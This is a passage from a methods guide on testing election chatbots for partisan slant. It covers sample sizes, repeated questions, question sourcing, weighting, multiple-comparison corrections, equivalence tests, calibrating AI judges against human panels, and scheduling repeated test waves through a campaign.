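The formula leaves out the cost of writing questions, which is high if each one needs partisan review, translation and a pilot. If preparing a question costs w and collecting and scoring an answer costs c, the best number of repeats for a given budget is (b/a) × √(w/c). At $20 per question and 80 cents per answer, √(w/c) is 5, so with b/a at 0.8 the best number is 4. It is lower for testers who copy answers by hand, because each answer costs them more.

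A small pilot can estimate a and b. The spread of repeated answers to the same question gives b. The spread of the question averages slightly overstates a because it includes some noise from the answers, so the tester subtracts b²/k from the square of that spread to get a². Values from an older model may not hold for a new one. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that stronger models varied less from one repeat to the next.

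Neither term includes errors that push every answer the same way, such as those from a judge model that leans left, and adding questions doesn't reduce these errors. In Messing's tests of safety and ideology, standard errors calculated without accounting for the choice of judge and the wording of instructions were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

### Comparing two waves

The best design is different for measuring a change in slant between two waves, or complete runs of the test. If both waves use the same questions, each question's long-run average cancels out when the tester subtracts one wave from the other. Only the noise in both waves' answers remains, so the variance of the change is 2b²/(nk). For 100 questions asked 5 times, the standard error is 0.051. With fresh questions in each wave, nothing cancels and the standard error is 0.150, so the tester could easily mistake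 a harder set of questions for a change in the chatbot.

The table gives standard errors for three ways of spending 500 answers per wave.

| Design | Average slant in one wave | Change, same questions | Change, same questions with separate drift | Change, fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 questions, 20 times | 0.203 | 0.051 | 0.112 | 0.287 |
| 100 questions, 5 times | 0.106 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.150 |
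| 500 questions, once | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.081 |

The figure of 0.051 holds only if any real change moves every question by the same amount. But a new batch of news articles could move answers about drug prices toward Alder and answers about immigration toward Brandt. If these separate drifts have a standard deviation of d, they add d²/n to the variance. The fourth column uses a d of 0.5, which raises the standard error to 0.071 for 100 questions and more than doubles it for 25.

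The separate drifts count as error if the 100 questions stand for everything voters ask, but not if the tester claims only that answers to these 100 questions changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction with the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions matter.

Using the same questions also helps when comparing two chatbots. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeats help so much here because the tester can't add problems.

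### Claims about a single question

Reporters often want to write that a chatbot favours Alder on drug prices. That claim is about one question, so the tester has to repeat that question rather than ask others. Suppose the tester asks it 20 times and 10 answers favour Alder. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 22 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 repeats, and reducing it to 5 takes almost 400.

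Metaxa and Engler advise repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, based on their own preliminary research. If a chatbot favours Alder about half the time, that many repeats gives a margin of error of 20 to 25 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always favours Alder from one that does so half the time, but not to distinguish 60 percent from 50. When the goal is an average over hundreds of questions, repeating each one 15 times would waste most of the budget.

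In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) got similar numbers by simulating tests of which brands chatbots recommend. It took 15 to 25 repeats to detect a large difference on a single question 80 percent of the time, and five repeats detected it less than 20 percent of the time. But one or two repeats were enough to rank 250 different questions reliably. Żatuchin works for a company that sells such audits, and withdrew an earlier version's fixed recommendations because they came from synthetic data. In the corrected version, Żatuchin recommends running a pilot of about 10 repeats, then calculating how many are needed. For 80 percent of the variance in question averages to reflect real differences between questions, the number of repeats should be 4b²/a², where a² is the variance between questions and b² is the variance between repeats of the same question.

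With an a of 1.0 and a b of 0.8, the result is 2.56, which rounds up to 3 repeats. If the tester is comparing near-identical wordings whose averages differ by only 0.2, the number rises to 64. Żatuchin also tried the method on another team's data, in which ChatGPT had taken the Political Compass Test 100 times. The first 10 rounds predicted the reliability of 20-round and 50-round averages to within 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good evidence that a short pilot can work for political questions too.

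The number of repeats also depends on what the tester measures. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots 50 patients' questions three times each. Two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question shared only about 17 or 18 percent of their cited web pages, but roughly 62 percent of the clinical concepts they added. Testers therefore need many more repeats to establish which news sites a chatbot cites on a given question than to establish the substance of its answer.

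Asking every question once, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did, is a reasonable way to estimate an average, but it can't show whether a chatbot usually gives a particular answer. A striking example from such a test is therefore only anecdotal evidence until someone repeats the question.

### Where the questions come from

Ideally, Miller's population of possible questions would be every question voters ask chatbots during the campaign. No public list of those questions exists, because the companies hold the logs. Outsiders therefore have to use substitutes to build a sampling frame, the list from which they draw questions.

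Public chat logs preserve people's real wording, but they come from users who agreed to share them, and they need filtering. Pu and colleagues took their questions from an online medical service and left out any addressed to a doctor, since people don't write to chatbots that way.

Surveys can reach a representative group of voters, but respondents describe the kinds of questions they ask chatbots and rarely remember the exact words. Surveys can also supply a realistic mix of opinions for testing them. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how important each issue was to them. Gemini recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany to 29 percent of them. A conventional matching formula based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended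 it to 19 or 20 percent, and 15 percent had voted for it.

With so many respondents, the margin of error on the 29 percent is about one point. The researchers grouped the voters into files of 20, so recommendations within a file may not be independent. Even if each file counted as a single observation, the margin would be about five points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between Gemini and the formula. The test's design still limits the finding, because voters don't usually give a chatbot their views as numbers from 1 to 11, and other issues might have produced a different gap.

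Search engines almost immediately publish data on what people in each region look up, which can reveal a local controversy that no survey covered. However, people may word their questions differently for a chatbot. Someone who types "brandt insulin vote" into a search engine may write three sentences to a chatbot.

Expert lists cover topics that logs and surveys miss. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions by hand about candidates, issues, voting and the result. For AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) kept 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*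 (2025) used a questionnaire that Swiss candidates had answered for a voting-advice service. But the number of questions on a topic in any such list reflects the experts' interests rather than how often voters ask about it.

The choice of questions can also overrepresent partisan disagreement. Törnberg and Schimmel, for example, used the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most. Those questions are suitable for studying how models respond to a partisan asker, but a model's average lean on them is a poor estimate of its lean on ordinary questions.

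The most defensible way to choose questions is to combine these sources, using surveys and search data to set the number of questions on each topic, chat logs to guide the wording, and experts to add what is missing.

### Weights and constituencies

A tester who has too many questions of one kind can correct for this by weighting the answers, but the choice of weights can change the result. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about candidates' positions, checking claims and how to vote, and a chatbot's average slant is 0.1 on the first kind, 0 on the second and 0.6 on the third. The unweighted average is 0.23.

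Weighting each kind of question by the share of users in Pew's survey who ask it (76, 71 and 40 percent) gives an average of 0.17. In Anthropic's logs, requests for voting advice made up only about 2 percent of election conversations. Using that share instead, and splitting the rest equally between the other two kinds, lowers the average to 0.06.

Much of the difference arises because the survey results are counts of people and the log results are counts of conversations. Someone who asks for voting advice once and for facts twenty times is counted once in each category in the survey, but mostly under facts in the logs. Weighting by people is better for estimating how many voters encounter slant, while weighting by conversations is better for describing the typical answer. Testers should choose a weighting before they see the scores and also publish the unweighted average.

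Weighting also reduces precision. If the questions vary equally within each kind, 99 questions weighted by the logs are as informative as about 69 unweighted ones, because the 33 questions about how to vote get very little weight.

The choice of constituencies matters in the same way. In a country with 400 seats, 40 of them close, a chatbot might have a slant of 0.3 in the close seats and none elsewhere. A test of all the seats would find an average slant of 0.03, while a test of only the close ones would find 0.3. The figure for close seats is more relevant to who wins, and the average is more relevant to what most voters see. The tester can estimate both by drawing seats at random within groups, such as close seats and each party's safe seats.

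The number of constituencies also limits precision, however many questions the tester asks in each. If slant varies between constituencies with a standard deviation of 0.5, a national estimate based on three of them has a standard error of at least 0.29. Demos's study of three Scottish constituencies is therefore better evidence about those places than about Scotland.

### Counting related answers as independent

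The 24 versions of the Alder and Brandt question are still one question about drug prices. The answers draw on the same facts and probably the same web pages, so they tend to lean the same way. A tester who counts them as 24 independent observations will report too small a margin of error.

The same mistake is easy to make with repeats. If 100 questions are asked 5 times each, entering all 500 scores into a standard formula gives a standard error of 0.057. That would be correct for 500 different questions, but the correct figure here is 0.106. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Cen and colleagues combined 573 questions with 22 variations to make 12,606 prompts, but for a claim about election questions in general, their sample size is closer to 573.

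One remedy is to average all the answers to each question and analyse the averages. Another is to resample whole questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this method to study models' safety-related behaviour. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing duplicates, and averages all the answers to the questions drawn. After the tester repeats this 10,000 times, the middle 95 percent of the averages form the confidence interval. If several questions concern the same electoral race, the tester should draw whole races instead of single questions.

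### Many comparisons at once

A test of seven chatbots on ten topics involves 70 comparisons. If none of the chatbots had any slant, a 5 percent threshold would still produce three or four significant results on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 97 percent. A tester who published only the most dramatic result would then almost certainly be reporting a slant that didn't exist.

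Kaplan checked for false alarms by comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Of 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, 2 appeared significant, as expected with a 5 percent threshold. Election testers can do the same by splitting one chatbot's repeated answers in half and comparing the halves.

Two standard corrections reduce the problem. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/70, the next with 0.05/69 and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/70, the next with 0.05 × 2/70 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last p-value that passes. This keeps the expected share of false findings among accepted findings below 5 percent.

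Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0020 and 0.0030, and the rest are above 0.05. Four results are significant without correction, three with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and two with the Holm correction. Holm suits a public accusation against a named company, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of topics to investigate further.

Either correction has to cover every comparison the tester made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, enforces this by correcting across all pairs of models, not just those the user wants to report. A tester can also name one main comparison in advance, such as each chatbot's overall slant, and label the others exploratory.

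### The smallest slant worth detecting

Before collecting answers, the tester should decide how small a slant the test needs to detect. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a true slant at the 5 percent significance level, and the smallest slant that meets it is 2.8 standard errors. That is 0.30 points for 100 questions asked 5 times each and 0.16 points for 500 questions asked once each. Kaplan points out that halving the detectable slant takes four times as many questions.

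A slant of 0.30 on the seven-point scale would result if three answers in ten moved one point toward the same party. Detecting an average slant of 0.1, about the size of the memory effect in the Princeton audit, would take nearly 1,300 questions, each asked once. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two settings on the same questions would take about 1,000 answers in each setting, if the change in setting shifts the answers to every question by the same amount. How much slant is worth detecting is a political judgement, so the tester should explain the choice.

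### Showing that slant is small

A test with very few questions will rarely find a statistically significant slant, even in a badly slanted chatbot. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is neutral, though the company that makes it may say so. To show that slant is small, the tester needs an equivalence test, which starts from a limit such as 0.3 points in either direction. If the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the average slant lies within that limit, the tester can conclude that the average slant is smaller than 0.3 points. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure consists of two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5 percent error rate.

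Suppose the measured average slant is 0.15 toward Republicans in all three designs in the earlier table. With 25 questions, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. With 100 questions, it runs from −0.02 to 0.32. Neither result is significant, and both intervals include a slant of 0.3, so both tests are inconclusive. With 500 questions, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24, and even the 95 percent interval excludes zero, so the test shows a slant that is smaller than the limit.

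The tester has to publish the limit before the test starts, or they can widen it until the chatbot passes. Kaplan used 0.3 points on a different seven-point scale as a reference, but acknowledges that this figure was not set before the measurements. Readers who prefer another limit can judge the result if the tester reports the narrowest range around zero that contains the 90 percent interval. In the example with 100 questions, that range is ±0.32.

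Answers to individual questions can be slanted even when the average slant is small. If the average is zero, a is 1.0 and the question averages follow a bell curve, about a third of the questions have a slant of more than one point toward one party or the other. The tester can ask the most lopsided questions another 20 times or more each. Claims about those questions should use only the new answers, because scores chosen for being extreme are usually less extreme when measured again. Kaplan saw this after a preliminary run suggested that harmful training had reduced a model's rate of acceptable answers by about 18 points. The drop was 12 points with newly written questions.

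## Scoring the answers

The sample-size calculations depend on every answer having a score from −3 to +3. To produce those scores, a tester can have a program count features of the text, ask a panel of people to rate each answer, or use an AI judge, which is a language model that scores the output of another. Counting is cheap and repeatable but can miss an obvious slant. People recognise slant, but they work slowly and often disagree about where it is. An AI judge can score thousands of answers in a day but may be slanted itself.

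### Counts that need no judgement

Suppose a chatbot's answer about drug prices names Alder first, spends 120 words on Alder's plan and 60 on Brandt's, and links to three pages on Alder's campaign website and one on Brandt's. A program can extract all of this, and the company can rerun the program and get the same figures. If the tester rotates the order of the names in the questions, an unslanted chatbot should name each candidate first about half the time.

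But the 120 words about Alder's plan could be a list of objections. Anthropic points out that a test comparing only length would miss an answer with more persuasive wording. Length is also a poor guide to quality. In a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones but more often incomplete. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) found in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

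Counts of sources have the same weakness. When ISD asked ordinary voting questions, government websites made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and 38 percent of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Testers also have to decide how to classify each source. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, treats Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, and another tester might classify them differently.

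Counts are most useful alongside other scores. If an AI judge rates the answers as slanted toward Alder, and Alder also gets more words and more links, the company will find the result harder to dismiss. If the counts are equal, the tester should read a sample of the answers to find out what caused the rating.

### A panel of election officials and experts

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought more than 40 people together in New York to rate chatbot answers. They included election officials from both parties, AI researchers and journalists. Software sent 26 questions through APIs to each of five models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral), for 130 answers in total. Nine teams of two to six people voted on whether each answer was biased, inaccurate, incomplete or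 harmful, and a label applied if more than half of the team voted for it.

Angwin and colleagues report that majorities found 51 percent of the answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. The 13 percent represents about 17 answers and doesn't measure partisan slant. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* gives the teams' definition of bias, which covered stereotypes, withholding information to one group's disadvantage, privileging a group, and political preferences that the facts don't support.

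The teams interpreted this definition in very different ways. When asked how to vote by text message in California, Mixtral began its reply with "¡Hablo español!", and two of the four raters called the answer biased because it assumed the asker spoke Spanish. Claude gave a vague answer about wearing a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, where the law prohibits it. The raters unanimously called that answer biased, but neither vote establishes which party a model favoured.

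Mixtral's answer also shows a problem with the majority rule. Two of the four votes were for bias, which is a tie, so the answer didn't count as biased. Bias produced more ties than any other category, so the 13 percent figure leaves out answers that half of a team judged biased.

Each team rated only two to five questions, and most questions went to a single team. If one team called many answers biased, nobody could tell whether the answers were worse or the team was stricter. Team members voted aloud, so they could influence one another. They also saw the models' names, and the software didn't shuffle the order of the answers. Proof News acknowledges that the names and the fixed order may have affected the ratings.

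A panel that scores slant can avoid most of these problems. The tester recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, hides the models' names, and has everyone score the answers privately before any discussion. All the panellists score some of the same answers, so the tester can identify which panellists are strict. The tester should also publish each party's average separately. If Democrats give an answer +2 because they think it favours the Republican, and Republicans give it −2 because they think it favours the Democrat, the overall average is zero, the same as if everyone had found the answer neutral.

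### ISD's reference answers and codebook

ISD documented its scoring much more thoroughly. In June 2026, it asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Three-quarters of the questions were ordinary ones about voting. The others were adversarial, meaning they were based on a false or misleading claim, such as that large numbers of noncitizens vote undetected.

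Before scoring the answers to the ordinary questions, ISD's researchers used official sources to write a reference answer to each question, with the relevant deadlines, exceptions and pending legal changes. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible faults. Seven analysts then coded each chatbot answer as accurate and complete, incomplete or unclear, outdated, inaccurate, or a refusal. They checked the coding on a sample of 300 answers. They reread another 300 in which the English and Spanish codes differed most, to check that the answers themselves differed in quality.

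In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish, mostly because more of the Spanish answers were incomplete. On the adversarial questions, the models refuted the false claim 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish.

Written reference answers let a critic dispute a particular fact instead of the whole score. One weakness is that the language model reviewed the answers before the analysts did, so analysts who relied on its flags may have overlooked faults it missed. ISD's description of its method also omits the rate of agreement between the original codes and the 300 rechecked ones, so readers can't tell how consistent the analysts were.

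A language model coded all 600 adversarial answers, using a codebook that ISD published in full. For each answer, the model first wrote down the false claim in the question, then classified the answer as refuting the claim, affirming it, taking no clear position or declining to respond. It also answered a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refutation linked to an official source. A table converted the combined results into one of nine codes. If two coders disagree about the final code, they can find the step where they diverged.

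The codebook also has faults that other testers should avoid. ISD left the models' names in the data and told the AI judge to ignore them, but also told it that the strongest brand had produced the clearest fabrication. ISD told the judge to expect few top marks and to recheck any model that received almost only top marks. Instructions like these can bias the scores toward what the researchers expect.

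One of ISD's own examples shows how much a score can depend on a coding rule. GPT-5.5 estimated that between 0 and 20 noncitizens vote undetected in a typical major Ohio election, cited a real audit and ruled out hundreds or thousands. Under its codebook, ISD counts this answer as affirming the false claim and adding a new one, reasoning that giving any estimate of something unmeasurable means accepting the premise. Another team could reasonably have called the answer a refutation. Because the rule is public, readers who disagree with it can recode such answers.

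Analysts checked 5 percent of the judge's codes, or about 30 answers, and put its accuracy between 92 and 100 percent. Even if all 30 codes were correct, the judge's true error rate could be almost 10 percent.

ISD lists other limits. It asked each question once, with no follow-up and no chat history, and reached five of the six models through APIs. It also chose states partly because their election rules had changed or were in dispute, so the results don't estimate how the models perform nationwide.

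None of ISD's codes records which party an error helps, but a tester can adapt the method to measure slant. For the Alder and Brandt question, the reference answer might list five important facts about each plan. An answer that includes all five for Alder but only two for Brandt is lopsided, and anyone with the list can check the count. Choosing the facts takes judgement, so partisans from both sides should agree on the list before the test.

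### Two AI judges and Llama 4

Hand-coding tens of thousands of answers is impractical, so most large tests rely on AI judges. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the answers to its paired prompts, then had GPT-5 score the answers to 250 of those prompts for each model as a check. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the two judges agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. The models may be more consistent, but two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

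The judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, which Claude gave by far the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted the polite but empty answers described earlier. Anthropic found that GPT-5 also accepted pairs in which both answers were helpful but one made a clearer and more persuasive case, with deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude marked both kinds of pair as uneven.

Claude's reading is closer to Anthropic's instructions, which include evidence and persuasiveness in the comparison. But because the judges disagree, Llama 4's score of 66 percent depends partly on which one is used. Some of the difference may also be technical, because Anthropic counted a pair as even-handed if Claude gave that option a probability above 50 percent, while GPT-5 chose an option directly, and the two cut-offs may not match exactly.

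*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences when AI judges from three developers graded the same pairs of political texts. The strictest judge called 85.9 percent of the pairs even-handed and the most lenient 97.2 percent, so the strictest found about five times as many lopsided pairs. But all three agreed on which topics were worst and which side the texts favoured. An AI judge's scores are therefore more reliable for comparing topics or chatbots than for measuring exactly how often a chatbot is even-handed.

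### Calibrating an AI judge

Calibration means comparing a judge's scores with scores the tester already trusts, and revising the judge's instructions until the two agree well enough. The tester needs a reference set, perhaps 400 answers scored by a politically balanced panel. The tester uses half of these answers to revise the instructions and must hold back the other half for a final check, because the judge's scores will agree more closely with the panel's on the answers used for revision than on new ones.

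*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average scores of three AI judges with human ratings of 100 answers, on the same scale from −3 to +3. The researchers deliberately chose the kind of answer on which the judges agreed least. The correlation was 0.626, which means the judges' scores account for about 39 percent of the variation in the human ratings. This is good enough for comparing the averages of large groups of answers, but not for accusing a chatbot over a single answer. The human raters were three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, so the comparison doesn't show how a politically balanced panel would have scored the answers.

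A few control answers with a known slant can test whether the judge's zero is neutral. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave an average of 50.1 to a clearly left-leaning answer, −62.3 to a clearly right-leaning one and 15.5 to a balanced one. These scores separate the three answers but place the balanced one left of centre. With only one balanced answer, we can't tell whether the judges scored it wrongly or it did lean slightly left. A tester should write several such controls and have people from both parties approve them.

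The judges should come from companies whose chatbots aren't in the test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which looked for favouritism between countries in international conflicts, tested no Anthropic models, so its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, never scored answers from its own model family. The judge had to quote both answers to support each score and name the country that any inconsistency favoured. Scores from a second judge, GLM-4.7, led to the same main conclusions. Chalkidis also excluded models from the judges' developers, but found that the DeepSeek judge deviated most from the other two and that the judges agreed least on the war in Ukraine.

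When a test covers all the major chatbots, few capable AI judges come from companies that aren't being tested. The tester can instead use judges from several of the tested companies, and never let a judge score its own company's answers. Publishing each judge's scores separately will show whether the result depends on any one judge.

The tester should also remove the chatbots' names, including phrases in which a chatbot identifies itself, and hide any settings the judge doesn't need to know. The Princeton judges, for example, didn't know which answers had used memory.

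When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. If Alder's answer always came first, a preference for the first answer would look like a slant toward Democrats. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges by presenting pairs of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored the order would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from that and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most consistent judges when they scored the same pairs again, so repeating the scoring would not have revealed their bias. Scoring every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for it.

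Judges can also react to party names. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), language models rated statements as more positive when the researchers attributed them to Austria's Greens or Social Democrats than when no party was named. The models rated statements attributed to the conservative People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party as more negative. In an earlier study, human coders reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models are more than two years old, but a newer judge could have the same fault.

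To check for this, the tester swaps the party and candidate names in a copy of each answer and has the judge score both versions. An answer that scored −2 should then score +2. If it scores +1 instead, the slant in the text is half the difference between the scores, (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5, and the judge's own tilt toward the Democratic label is half their sum, (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. The calculation works only if the judge neither recognises the candidates from their policies nor penalises the swapped version for attributing policies to the wrong party, so the check is safest with hypothetical candidates or little-known races.

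### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a panel and an AI judge have both classified 200 pairs of answers, with these results.

| | Judge: slanted | Judge: even-handed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: slanted | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Panel: even-handed | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The judge and the panel agreed on 180 of the 200 pairs, or 90 percent, but the judge missed 14 of the 20 pairs that the panel considered slanted. A judge that called every pair even-handed would also agree with the panel 90 percent of the time.

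Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Norman and colleagues give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The panel called 10 percent of the pairs slanted and the judge 6 percent. If both had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on "slanted" 0.6 percent of the time and on "even-handed" 84.6 percent, so pₑ is 0.852. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two raters and graded scales.

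In Anthropic's test, too, the 92 percent agreement between Claude and GPT-5 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.55, because most pairs were even-handed and the judges would have agreed about 82 percent of the time by chance.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that when one label is rare, kappa can fall toward zero even if the judge handles the rare cases well, and recommends averaging the judge's success rates on the two labels instead. In the table, the judge identified 30 percent of the slanted pairs and 97 percent of the even-handed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 63 percent. A judge that called everything even-handed would get 50 percent. Balanced accuracy treats the panel's labels as correct, which is debatable for slant. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the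 chance-corrected figures. Publishing the whole table is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

The tester can also use the table to correct the results of the full test. Suppose the judge calls 8 percent of all pairs slanted. It wrongly flags 3.3 percent of even-handed pairs and catches 30 percent of slanted ones, so the estimated true rate is (8 − 3.3) / (30 − 3.3), or about 18 percent. But the 30 percent comes from only 20 slanted pairs, and the share the judge really catches could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. The true rate of slant could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to 42 percent. To narrow that range, a reference set needs many slanted answers, even if they are rare in the full test. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more general statistical method that estimates the graders' biases and the models'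 results together.

Even a good kappa doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favour one party. Suppose the 20 slanted pairs were split evenly between the parties, and the judge caught five of the pro-Republican pairs but only one of the pro-Democratic ones. Five of the six pairs it correctly flagged would favour the Republicans, suggesting a strong slant where the panel found none overall. The tester should use three labels (favours the Democrat, favours the Republican, even-handed) and report the judge's errors for each.

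### NewsBench

NewsBench is one of the most thorough attempts to calibrate AI judges of political answers. Forum AI, which develops expert-guided evaluations of AI systems, built it with co-authors from Stanford University and the University of Washington. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former or current government leaders helped define the standards. Other specialists used those standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team then revised the AI judges' instructions using these labels and tested the judges on new answers.

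The experts agreed on a flowchart for judging neutrality, which starts with the type of question the user asked. For example, a chatbot should faithfully carry out a request for a one-sided argument, but it should correct a false premise in a loaded question without overcorrecting. The flowchart classifies each answer as neutral or not neutral, and a second flowchart classifies those that are not neutral as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

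On the new answers, the specialists' agreement had an alpha of 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for the direction of a lean. The human fact-checkers agreed much less about whether a claim was true (0.39), mostly because they differed on how strictly to read phrases such as "most states". Wilde and colleagues measured the AI judges with the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a label the judge finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. Averaged across the labels, the scores were 0.85 for neutrality and 0.73 for direction, where 1 is perfect.

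These figures show that trained people and AI judges can apply Forum AI's rules fairly consistently, but not that the rules are fair, because people who follow the same flowchart will tend to agree even if it favours one side. Outsiders can't easily check the rules for bias, since the full flowcharts are proprietary. Forum AI has published the question categories and some of the principles, and acknowledges that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

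Another weakness is that the judges came from companies whose models were being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 judged neutrality and GPT-5.4 judged direction, while the tested models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The published agreement figures combine answers from all the companies' models, so they don't show whether a judge was more lenient toward its own company's model.

On about 3,100 questions each, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the neutrality test 83 percent of the time, Claude 82 percent, GPT-5.5 75 percent and Grok 4.3 70 percent. Among failures with a clear direction, left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini. Grok's failures leaned right by 4.2 to 1. Convovo's forced-choice test also found that a GPT model favoured Democrats and a Grok model favoured Republicans. Because the two tests used very different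 methods, their agreement strengthens the evidence about which way GPT and Grok models lean.

The exact ratios are less reliable. If a chatbot had 500 left-leaning failures and no right-leaning ones, a judge that got the direction wrong 7 percent of the time would report 465 left-leaning and 35 right-leaning, or about 13 to 1. A judge that made half as many mistakes would report about 28 to 1 for the same answers.

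## Repeating the test through a campaign

Even a carefully calibrated score describes a chatbot only on the days testers collected its answers, so one round of testing in August is weak evidence about what voters read in late October. Repeating the test shows whether a slant lasts and roughly when it appeared, which narrows the possible causes.

### When to test

A schedule for the race between Alder and Brandt could look like this.

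| When | Waves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the vote | Four in two weeks, with 20 repeats of each question instead of 5 | Establishes the chatbot's usual score |
| From 20 weeks to two weeks before | One a week | Catches changes during the campaign |
| Last two weeks | One every other day | Many voters ask late, and little time remains to correct a fault |
| Two weeks after | One | Shows whether a late change outlasted the election |

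There is some evidence that voters ask chatbots about elections close to election day. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports usage data that Microsoft supplied for its chatbot around three German state elections in 2024. Questions that were probably about the elections rose sharply around each election day, to a few thousand over four days, though some users may only have wanted the results.

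Any waves run before the primaries can cover parties and issues but not the nominees. The election result changes many answers, so the tester should compare the wave after the vote with earlier ones only on questions whose answers don't depend on who won, such as what each party proposed on drug prices.

### A fixed core, a rotating part and controls

Most of the questions should stay the same in every wave, since reusing them makes a change much easier to detect. These fixed questions can't cover an issue that arises during the campaign, so the tester adds a few new ones to each wave about the week's news. Scores on the new questions aren't comparable from week to week, but mirrored pairs still show whether the chatbot treated both candidates alike that week.

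The tester also needs control questions unrelated to politics. If the core and control scores shift in the same week, the company has probably updated the whole model. If only the core scores shift, the cause is more likely to be an election filter, new search results or deliberate interference. A shift in both doesn't clear the company, however, because a general update can also change how a model treats the parties.

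Cen and colleagues built their study of the 2024 US election in a similar way. Of their 573 election questions, 158 had answers that shouldn't change during the campaign, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. The other 415 had answers that might change with events, such as who would win a particular state. They added 32 control questions on school mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Testers can use these to detect a change in a chatbot's ability, but not in its balance. A tester interested in slant could add mirrored pairs of questions about consumer products, such as asking for the case for one washing machine and then the case for its rival.

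The researchers in the 2024 study also had to adjust when Joe Biden left the race on 21 July. Two days later, they added questions about Kamala Harris. They kept the questions about Biden, so the older series continued unbroken.

### AlgorithmWatch's three rounds

AlgorithmWatch's tests in 2023 and 2024 are an early example of repeated testing. The products have changed so much since then that the error rates are only of historical interest, but testers today face the same problems in interpreting their results.

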